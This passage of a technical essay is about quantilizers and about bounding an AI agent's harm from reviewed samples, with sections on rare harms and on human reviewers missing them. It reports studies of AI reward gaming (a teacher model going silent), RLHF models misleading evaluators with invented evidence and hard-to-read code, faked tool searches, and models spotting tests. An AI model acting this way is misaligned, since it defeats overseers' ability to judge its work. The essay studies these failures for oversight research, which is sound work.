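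Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even an ideal learner has this problem. Their Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person behaves. It starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then shifts weight toward those that fit the person's record. A hypothesis that fits can be extended with a clause under which the person does whatever maximizes the score after some event that has never happened before. Past data can't favor the original over the extended hypothesis, because both have made the same predictions so far. The extended one gets less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight.

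If the clause adds 20 bits, the imitator must assign the maximizing behavior a probability of roughly one in a million once the event occurs, even if the person would never act that way. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer extremely slowly as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

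Their theorem concerns agents with a limit on KL divergence, and such an agent can use its whole allowance to make one rare behavior likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is safer, because it can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in 10,000. But k has to include that chance, and reviewers who had seen only people's actions would have put it at zero. The same gap between people and a model of them weakens MIRI's argument that quantilizers will avoid handing their task to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under γ. People may hardly ever do that, but the model could still give it a higher probability.

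Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side to make a small sentiment model rate the student's replies as positive, while limiting the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (nats measure divergence using natural logarithms). The trained teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides are silent, staying silent adds very little divergence. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation's fixed length. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

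If the original model does something in about one in 22,000 conversations, a policy that always does it diverges from the model by at least 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the imitator probably makes such silence more likely than people do. But Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, and the experiment's allowances were large for a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from γ by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Ten nats correspond to a q of about one in 22,000, and 20 nats to about one in 485 million. The experiment is therefore better evidence about extremely selective quantilizers than about mild ones.

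Imitators can also fall short of people in simpler ways. The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, which is about combining imitation with score maximization, describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles but not in the way a person does. If it learns to fill in the grid by imitating a person, it will usually get the puzzle wrong, but reviewers who watched only the person would see a correct solution.

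Sampling from an imitator without selecting for high-scoring actions may be fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. A quantilizer does select, so its reviewers should see actions sampled from the model, because only the model's average harm includes the harm from its inhuman actions. Even so, a one-in-a-million behavior will almost never turn up in a sample small enough for people to review.

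Cohen and colleagues propose building on a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action 50%, 40% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

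As long as the correct hypothesis stays in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the person to choose a given action. This is the earlier inequality with r = 1. A quantilizer could be built to make no action more than 1/q times as likely as this imitator does, and to ask for help when it can't act within that limit. Reviews of people's own actions would then give a bound on its cost. If the correct hypothesis was among the original candidates, designers can make it very likely to stay in the set by keeping more hypotheses.

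In a toy test, the cautious imitator stood in for a travel agent whose clients quit if the restaurant recommendations they receive clearly stop matching their tastes. Starting with about half a million hypotheses, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but where catastrophe is possible, the researchers are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

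Even when people are the source, a quantilizer usually has only recordings of what they did. Carey worked with 901 recorded attempts to drive the car out of the valley, 3,835 attempts to make the robot hop, and 380 games of pinball. The car's stated score was how far right it went, and the robot's was how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize these scores parked the car on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finish line, and tipped the robot over. The quantilizers avoided the worst of these failures, but the theorem did not strictly apply to them, for two reasons.

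One gap is that the quantilizers had only samples from γ. At q = 0.01, the hopping robot learned from about 38 attempts, and the same setting would leave about four games of pinball. The other gap is that a network trained on the selected attempts only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. In the hopping task, the networks predicted a push of −1, 0 or 1 at each joint, and the robot applied the average of the prediction. If half the attempts had pushed a joint forward and half back, the robot would have applied no force to it, even though every attempt had.

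Designers can close the second gap by selecting actions directly instead of training a network on them. They draw candidates from γ, score them with U and pick at random from the top fraction, so every action the agent takes comes from γ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates and takes the highest-scoring one. An action can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, which has probability at most n·γ(a). Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

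### The reference policy or the quantilizer's proposals

Reviewers can also judge the actions that survive this selection before the agent carries any of them out. The average cost of these actions is the quantilizer's expected cost, so the designer doesn't have to multiply it by 1/q.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions, two have a cost of 50 each and the quantilizer draws from the top ten. A reviewer who looks at 100 random draws from γ has an 82% chance of seeing neither harmful action. If both are in the top ten, a fifth of the quantilizer's proposals are harmful, so a reviewer who looks at 100 proposals will see about 20 harmful ones. If neither is in the top ten, the quantilizer will never propose a harmful action, so the reviewer won't see one.

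Each proposal takes about 1/q draws from γ to produce. There is also a middle course, because the top 1% of actions makes up a tenth of the top 10%. Reviewers can judge proposals from a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the designer can multiply their average by 10. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the options are:

| What reviewers judge | Draws from γ per reviewed action | Multiply the average cost by |
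|---|---|---|
| Actions from γ | 1 | 100 |
| Proposals at q = 0.1 | about 10 | 10 |
| Proposals at q = 0.01 | about 100 | 1 |

Drawing an action from a model usually takes much less time than reviewing one, so it often makes sense to review the quantilizer's own proposals. This is much less practical when people have to supply the actions, or when q is tiny. At q = 0.000001, producing 1,000 proposals to review would take about a billion draws.

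The estimate also holds only for the U and q that produced the proposals, whereas an estimate of γ's cost holds for any U and q. If reviewers find nothing wrong with the top ten actions and the designers then revise U, a different ten may rank highest, and the reviewers may have seen none of them.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing which outputs get true-reward labels when a model is trained against an imperfect judge. Because the true reward is unknown, the paper considers the worst-case loss over a class of rewards. This loss depends partly on how well the labeled outputs cover what the trained model produces, and it can be unbounded if the model often produces outputs that were very rare in the labeled sample. A quantilizer never proposes an action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, so a sample from γ always covers the proposals to within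 that factor. A designer who expects to revise U could split the reviewers' time between actions sampled from γ and the current proposals. Reviewing the proposals would give a direct estimate of the current version's expected harm, and reviewing the sample from γ would give a looser bound that still holds after U is revised.

Proposals may be harder to judge than ordinary draws from γ because they are the actions that score best. If U reflects what people approve of, a harmful action is more likely to score well when its harm is hard to see. Reviewing proposals also avoids the factor of 1/q only for harm that reviewers notice. The theorem still applies to the missed cost m, so E_Q[m] can be as large as E_γ[m]/q. In the earlier example, reviewers recognized only one of the two harmful actions, and reviewing γ led to a bound of 5 when the true figure could be 10. If both actions are in the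 top ten, reviewing the proposals also gives 5.

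## How much a sample with no visible harm proves

Finding no harm in 3,000 actions drawn from γ does not prove that γ is harmless, because some harmful actions may be too rare to have appeared in the sample. This would be true even if reviewers judged the cost of every action correctly, and real reviewers miss things.

### The rule of three

Let p be the prevalence of harm, the share of γ's actions that are harmful. One draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

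n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n harmless draws, one can say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 3/n. For 3,000 draws the limit is 0.1%. If prevalence were higher, all 3,000 draws would be harmless less than 5% of the time.

The quantilizer theorem also limits how often a quantilizer does harm, because a cost of 1 for every harmful action and 0 for every other is a valid cost function. If a fraction p of γ's actions are harmful, the quantilizer does harm at most p/q of the time. A clean sample of n draws limits p to about 3/n at 95% confidence, so it limits the quantilizer's rate of harm to about 3/(nq). With 3,000 clean draws and q = 0.01, the limit is 10%. The rate would reach 10% if 0.1% of γ's actions were harmful and all of them ranked in the top 1% by U.

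| Harmless actions reviewed | Limit for γ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | no limit | no limit |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | no limit |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Showing that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does harm less than 1% of the time takes about 30,000 draws from the reference policy with no visible harm. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Finding no harm in 300 of the quantilizer's own proposals would give the same 1% limit, but only for the current U and q.

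The 3 used for 95% confidence becomes 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes a little more than twice as many reviews, while lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many.

The limit for γ holds only if the draws are independent. If the 3,000 actions come from 30 long runs, and a run that goes wrong does so throughout, the sample counts as about 30 draws and the limit is closer to 10% than 0.1%.

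One harmful action in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the designer removes that kind of action from γ, they need a new sample after each change, because treating the old one as clean can understate the harm that remains. Suppose γ contains 300 kinds of harmful action, each with a probability of one in 100,000, for a total prevalence of 0.3%. A sample of 3,000 will turn up about nine of them. Removing those nine kinds leaves a prevalence of 0.29%, almost three times the 0.1% limit that the rule of three would give.

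### Rare harms can dominate the average

Prevalence counts all harms equally, but k is a limit on average cost. Suppose that one in 100 of γ's actions does harm with a cost of 1, and one in 100,000 does harm with a cost of 10,000. The mild harm adds 0.01 to γ's expected cost and the severe harm adds 0.1, for a total of 0.11. The severe harm accounts for about 90% of that total, even though it is 1,000 times rarer.

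A sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 mild harms but has a 97% chance of containing no severe ones. If it contains no severe ones, the average judged cost will be about 0.01. A designer who used that average as k, with q = 0.01, would promise an expected cost of at most 1, when the true figure could be about 11.

A standard 95% interval for the average cost, calculated from a sample with no severe harm, runs from roughly 0.006 to 0.014, which excludes the true average of 0.11. The other 3% of samples include a severe harm, which raises the estimate to 3.3 or more, at least 30 times too high. The estimates would be correct on average over many samples, but hardly any single estimate would be close.

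Scoring risks instead of outcomes can help. Taylor's cost is an average over possible outcomes, so a dangerous action has a cost even when it happens to end well. Suppose the severe harm is a fatal crash, and a driver who runs a red light has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one. Reviewers who count only crashes will find one per 100,000 trips. If they instead give every run red light a cost of 10,000/1,000 = 10, they will find one per 100 trips, or about 30 in the sample, and their average will be close to the truth. But they need another source for the one in 1,000 figure, because 30 run red lights without a crash are far too few to establish it.

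### A cap on the worst action

When dangerous actions are rare, no sample can bound the average cost unless there is a limit on how much a single action can cost. Suppose a designer's rule gives some positive k as an upper bound on the average cost whenever n reviewed actions are all harmless. Suppose also that the reference policy γ includes one harmful action, with a probability of 1/(1,000n) and a cost of 2,000nk. The sample misses this action 99.9% of the time, and the designer then announces a bound of k, although the true average is 2k. Raising the action's cost further can make the error arbitrarily large.

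If no action can cost more than C, a clean sample does give a bound. With 95% confidence,

E_γ[c] ≤ 3C/n, and so E_Q[c] ≤ 3C/(nq).

With C = 10,000 and n = 3,000, the limit is 10 for γ and 1,000 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the example with mild and severe harms, a careful designer who knew C would add an allowance of 10 for severe harms to the 0.01 that reviewers observed. The resulting k is about 90 times the true average. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take 300,000 draws with no severe harm, but γ would probably produce at least one in that many draws, since it produces three on average.

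Some guarantees need no cap. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses simulated runs of a robot to give separate bounds on quantities including expected cost, the probability of failure and value at risk, which is the cost that only a chosen share of runs exceeds. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives a simple bound on value at risk. After 3,000 reviews, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of γ's actions cost more than the worst one in the sample. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore exceeds that cost less than 10% of the time, but by an unknown amount.

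A cap on c has to come from knowledge about the world, because a maximum score of 100 on the reviewers' scale limits only the judged cost. The best source is probably a restriction on what the agent can affect. An agent that can spend at most $500 of a customer's money can't lose more than that by spending it. But the cap must cover every way the action could do harm. An agent with a small trading account might still help set off a market crash, and a cheap drink can contain milk that the customer is allergic to.

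A designer who can't rule out such routes could set the cap at the worst outcome imaginable, but that cap would be too high to be useful. If cost is measured in deaths and the cap is eight billion, it would take 24 billion draws with no visible harm to lower the upper limit on γ to one expected death per action.

Records of past accidents may be more informative when γ is a group of people doing a familiar job. Insurance claims and accident reports can cover millions of actions, and severe harms often appear in them even if nobody reviews the actions. These records are weaker evidence about a model trained to imitate those people.

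Marklund and colleagues argue that great damage takes skill, which is also some reason to expect severe harms to be rare under γ. But rarity alone doesn't keep the expected harm low. If harms ten times worse are exactly ten times rarer, each level of severity adds the same amount to the average, and the total keeps growing until it reaches a cap. To prevent this, the probability of harm has to fall faster than its severity rises, and a sample with no severe harms can't show how fast it falls.

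### Larger samples with automated graders

Few teams could review 300,000 actions by hand, but language models can grade that many. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed the old model's reply from past conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. GPT-5 Thinking classified the replies using written instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior.

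Even at this scale, the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If γ did something harmful at that rate, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it as often as once in 2,000 actions. OpenAI still recommends adversarial testing and separate analysis of rare risks, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

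Unexpected kinds of misbehavior are harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues planned a test for them on about 700,000 sampled replies. They assumed that their auditors would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raise the 3 in the rule of three to about 20, so the test could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would have given about one in 233,000, but it assumes that the auditors would notice a single occurrence.

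A large sample also has to match real use. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real system. A designer with q = 0.01 who relied on the prediction would have promised a rate of at most 0.17%, when the correct limit was 3.5%. The median error across predictions was only a factor of 1.5, but the rule of three does not account for this kind of error at any sample size.

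If γ is a modern language model, it may also behave differently when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. A sample with no visible harm is therefore weaker evidence about γ when it comes from obvious tests than when it comes from realistic ones.

### Reaching rarer harms with fewer samples

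Importance sampling makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a deliberately less safe version of a model by altering its internal activations, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusing requests. They sample n outputs x₁, …, xₙ from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

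(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. Suppose the unsafe version produces harm one time in ten, and each harmful output is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Then 500 samples will contain about 50 harmful outputs, each counting as 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50/1,000/500, or one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harm at all 95% of the time. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Replacing h with a cost would give an estimate of expected cost.

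The unsafe version must be able to produce every output that the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by mixing in some of the original model's predictions, but the mixture doesn't make every harm common. Finding no harm in a sample is therefore reassuring only about the harms that the alteration makes more likely. If it makes insults more likely but leaves subtle coding errors as rare as before, 500 samples will reveal no more about coding errors than 500 samples from the original model would.

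These estimates also apply to one prompt at a time, and prompts differ greatly. Rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing one answer per prompt can also miss harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but over 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A quantilizer draws many candidates for the same situation, so it will encounter answers that a single draw rarely produces. In this experiment, a small language model trained to score harmful answers judged harm, and a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, judged flattery and made-up facts.

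Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability P of a particular harmful output, which is usually above zero even if the model has never produced it. They convert P to a score, −log(−log P), and find that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given level falls roughly linearly as the level rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

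Researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Since k has to be an upper limit, a designer would need to add a large margin. Extrapolation can also miss harms with a separate cause. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an unusual phrase that no test prompt includes, the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

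To reduce the computation needed, Jones and colleagues mostly counted an output as harmful only if it matched a fixed sentence or contained a keyword from it. This method could miss the same instructions in different words. In tests of power-seeking and similar behavior, they counted a particular multiple-choice answer as harmful.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare responses in stages, using a method called RARETRAP. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets a cutoff that keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new set of 1,000, whose responses all meet the cutoff, and repeats the process. Each stage reaches responses about ten times rarer than the last. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, where severity meant the length of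 a response, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set passed the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses, and an ordinary sample of that size would contain only about one response over 20,000 tokens.

Length is easy to compute and takes every intermediate value, but harm may do neither. If an agent's worst action has no milder versions, keeping the most harmful tenth at each stage won't lead toward it. The prompts are also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often a behavior occurs in real use. RARETRAP agreed closely with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they make no claim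 about its accuracy for much rarer events.

People could do the judging in some of these methods. A small team could judge 500 outputs in a week, and 3,700 is feasible, although RARETRAP would need the scores from each stage before it could start the next. But each method estimates how often its judge would call an output harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a strong enough misaligned system can produce harm that escapes detection. If the judge misses every instance of some kind of harm, the estimate for that harm is zero, regardless of which model produces the outputs or how many the judge sees.

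## Why reviewers miss harms they could recognize

Reviewers can judge a harmful action harmless even when they have clear instructions, a proper sample and all the information they need. When two people checked the ordering agent's conversations, one often caught a real defect that the other missed. Each miss lowers the judged cost and any k that a designer bases on reviewers' scores.

If reviewers miss the same share of every kind of harm, the error is modest. For example, if they catch 70% of each kind, γ's true average cost is about 1.4 times the judged average. The error is much larger if they tend to miss the most severe harms. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss harms because the harms are rare, the output is persuasive or the checking is shallow, but most of the research on rarity comes from tasks very unlike reading an AI agent's actions.

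### Rare harms

People searching for something rare often overlook it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment that first showed it. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The usual explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they answer "present".

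A reviewer who sets a stricter standard for flagging misses more harmful actions, even if they can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before. Suppose each action gives a reviewer an impression of how harmful it looks. Impressions average 0 for harmless actions and 3 for harmful ones, and in both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who flags everything above 1.5 misses 7% of harmful actions and flags 7% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to 0.6%.

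A reviewer who has lost some of the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones is worse off than the reluctant reviewer. If harmful actions gave an average impression of only 1, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 would also miss 31% of them, and would flag 31% of harmless ones. To cut misses back to 7%, this reviewer would have to flag 69% of harmless actions. In a sample of 3,000 actions, nearly all harmless, that is about 2,070 false alarms. The reluctant reviewer could achieve the same miss rate with about 200. A designer can therefore fix a shifted threshold by asking reviewers to flag more and sending what they flag to a more careful colleague.

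Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search task with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly toward answering "absent" (g = −1.80, where g measures a difference in standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (g = 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

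The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers reported too little data.

Most of these comparisons used a prevalence of 2–5%, while a quantilizer's designer may need to show that prevalence is below 0.01%. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied rates closer to this in a game where players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items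 were different objects, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

A gap like this could badly distort k. In the earlier example, one in 100 of γ's actions did harm with a cost of 1, and one in 100,000 did harm with a cost of 10,000. If reviewers caught 92% of the mild harms and 27% of the severe ones, they would catch about 92% of all harmful actions but miss two thirds of the cost. Even in a very large sample, the average judged cost would be about 0.036 instead of 0.11.

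### Getting reviewers to flag more

A careful reviewer may still set a strict threshold. In the bell-curve model, when 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible sets the threshold at about 3 and misses half of the harmful actions. Paying reviewers only for accuracy therefore gives them a reason to miss harm. Because k has to be an upper limit, the designer should usually penalize a miss much more than a false alarm.

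Kunar and colleagues tried several ways of changing people's thresholds. In one experiment, untrained participants looked for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. The researchers told some participants that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This false feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms, and it did not make participants better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In other experiments, stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped with a search for letters but not with mammograms.

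Other remedies have often failed. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) list failed attempts, including forcing people to respond more slowly and showing them half of the display at a time. Kunar and colleagues count adding a second searcher among the successes, but Peltier and Becker describe an early test of it as a failure. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more rare targets, but again with more false alarms. This is one argument for planting known harmful actions in the sample. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a similar idea.

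Designers can also choose better reviewers. In an earlier experiment that Peltier and Becker cite, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that those who did well when half the displays contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% did (a correlation of 0.67). A designer could therefore screen reviewers with a short test in which harmful actions are common, without showing them hundreds of harmless ones. The better searchers generally took longer to decide that a display had no target.

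Reviewers may miss harms because their attention wanders, as well as because their threshold for flagging is too high. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50% and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If the same is true of people reading agents' logs, shorter sessions may help more than telling them to flag more.

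All of these experiments concern visual search. Participants usually look at an image for a few seconds and know what the target looks like. Someone reviewing an agent's work may read for several minutes, has to work out what the agent did, and may be looking for dozens of kinds of harm. A reviewer who has read 500 harmless actions will probably expect the next one to be harmless too, so some version of the effect seems likely, but the percentages may differ.

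Another important difference is that reviewers of AI actions seldom learn whether they were right, because nobody has an answer key. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward answering "absent" was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. In recent studies of spotting cancerous blood cells and road hazards, the shift disappeared when participants got no feedback. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much rarity affects reviewers.

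### When the category of harm widens

People who get no feedback sometimes become more willing to flag things as harmful when harm becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots less common for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to keep their standard constant.

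One of their experiments was closer to reviewing AI actions. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies, ranging from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones less common for some participants. By the end, those participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start. Participants who kept seeing the same share of unethical proposals showed no such change.

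This widening tends to raise k, the safer direction for an error. But it mainly affects borderline cases, so it won't help a reviewer who misses an obvious harm by reading too quickly. It also makes reviews from different times hard to compare. If designers remove the worst actions from γ and ask the same people to review the new version, the reviewers may flag milder actions than before, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

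Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. Reviewers who have just read many harmful proposals from a quantilizer might therefore let mild harms pass in a sample from γ. Mixing the two sets of actions would at least lead reviewers to judge both by the same standard.

### Output that wins approval

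Reviewers may also miss more errors when a model has learned to please them. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a model to produce outputs that people, or an automated stand-in for them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF changed people's ability to spot wrong answers.

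Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task, with 250 questions for each. In the reading task, 35 evaluators each had three minutes per question. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

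| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings from a model of people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Ratings from a model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were barely more likely to be correct, but the rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and 18.3 points in programming. On the reading task, evaluators then approved more than half of the wrong answers.

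Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers compared false approvals only on questions that both versions had answered wrongly. Evaluators also worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for reading in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

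The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easier to find.

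It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF produces such models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimated made about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The models that scored the answers never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

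Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the second reading setting with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also found that the programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that setup.

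*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers truncate text in training, and that withholding the passage imitates human supervisors who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes some hurried review, but the result is then evidence about training with badly informed judges, and a careful developer could avoid much of the problem.

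The critique does not affect the measurements of the human evaluators. Whatever the reason the models learned to sound convincing, the evaluators did approve more wrong outputs from them. This supports the earlier warnings about a γ trained to please reviewers and a U that rewards what people approve of.

A detection rate measured on one version of γ may be wrong for the next. In the first reading setting, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after. If every miss is equally harmful, a designer who used the earlier rate to correct the later judgments would set k at about 60% of its true value.

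### Effort and trust

The experiments on checking AI agents' work are closer to a reviewer's job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some realized only after something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

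The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had an error that made an automatic check fail. In the rest, the code passed the check but had a "silent" defect, which participants could have found by reading the code or testing it against the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

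Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). A reviewer only has to notice a problem rather than fix it, and participants noticed the defect in at least 32 cases (45%). The rarity of errors can't explain the misses, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong.

Nearly all participants did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to compute a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, their checks produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it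 meant.

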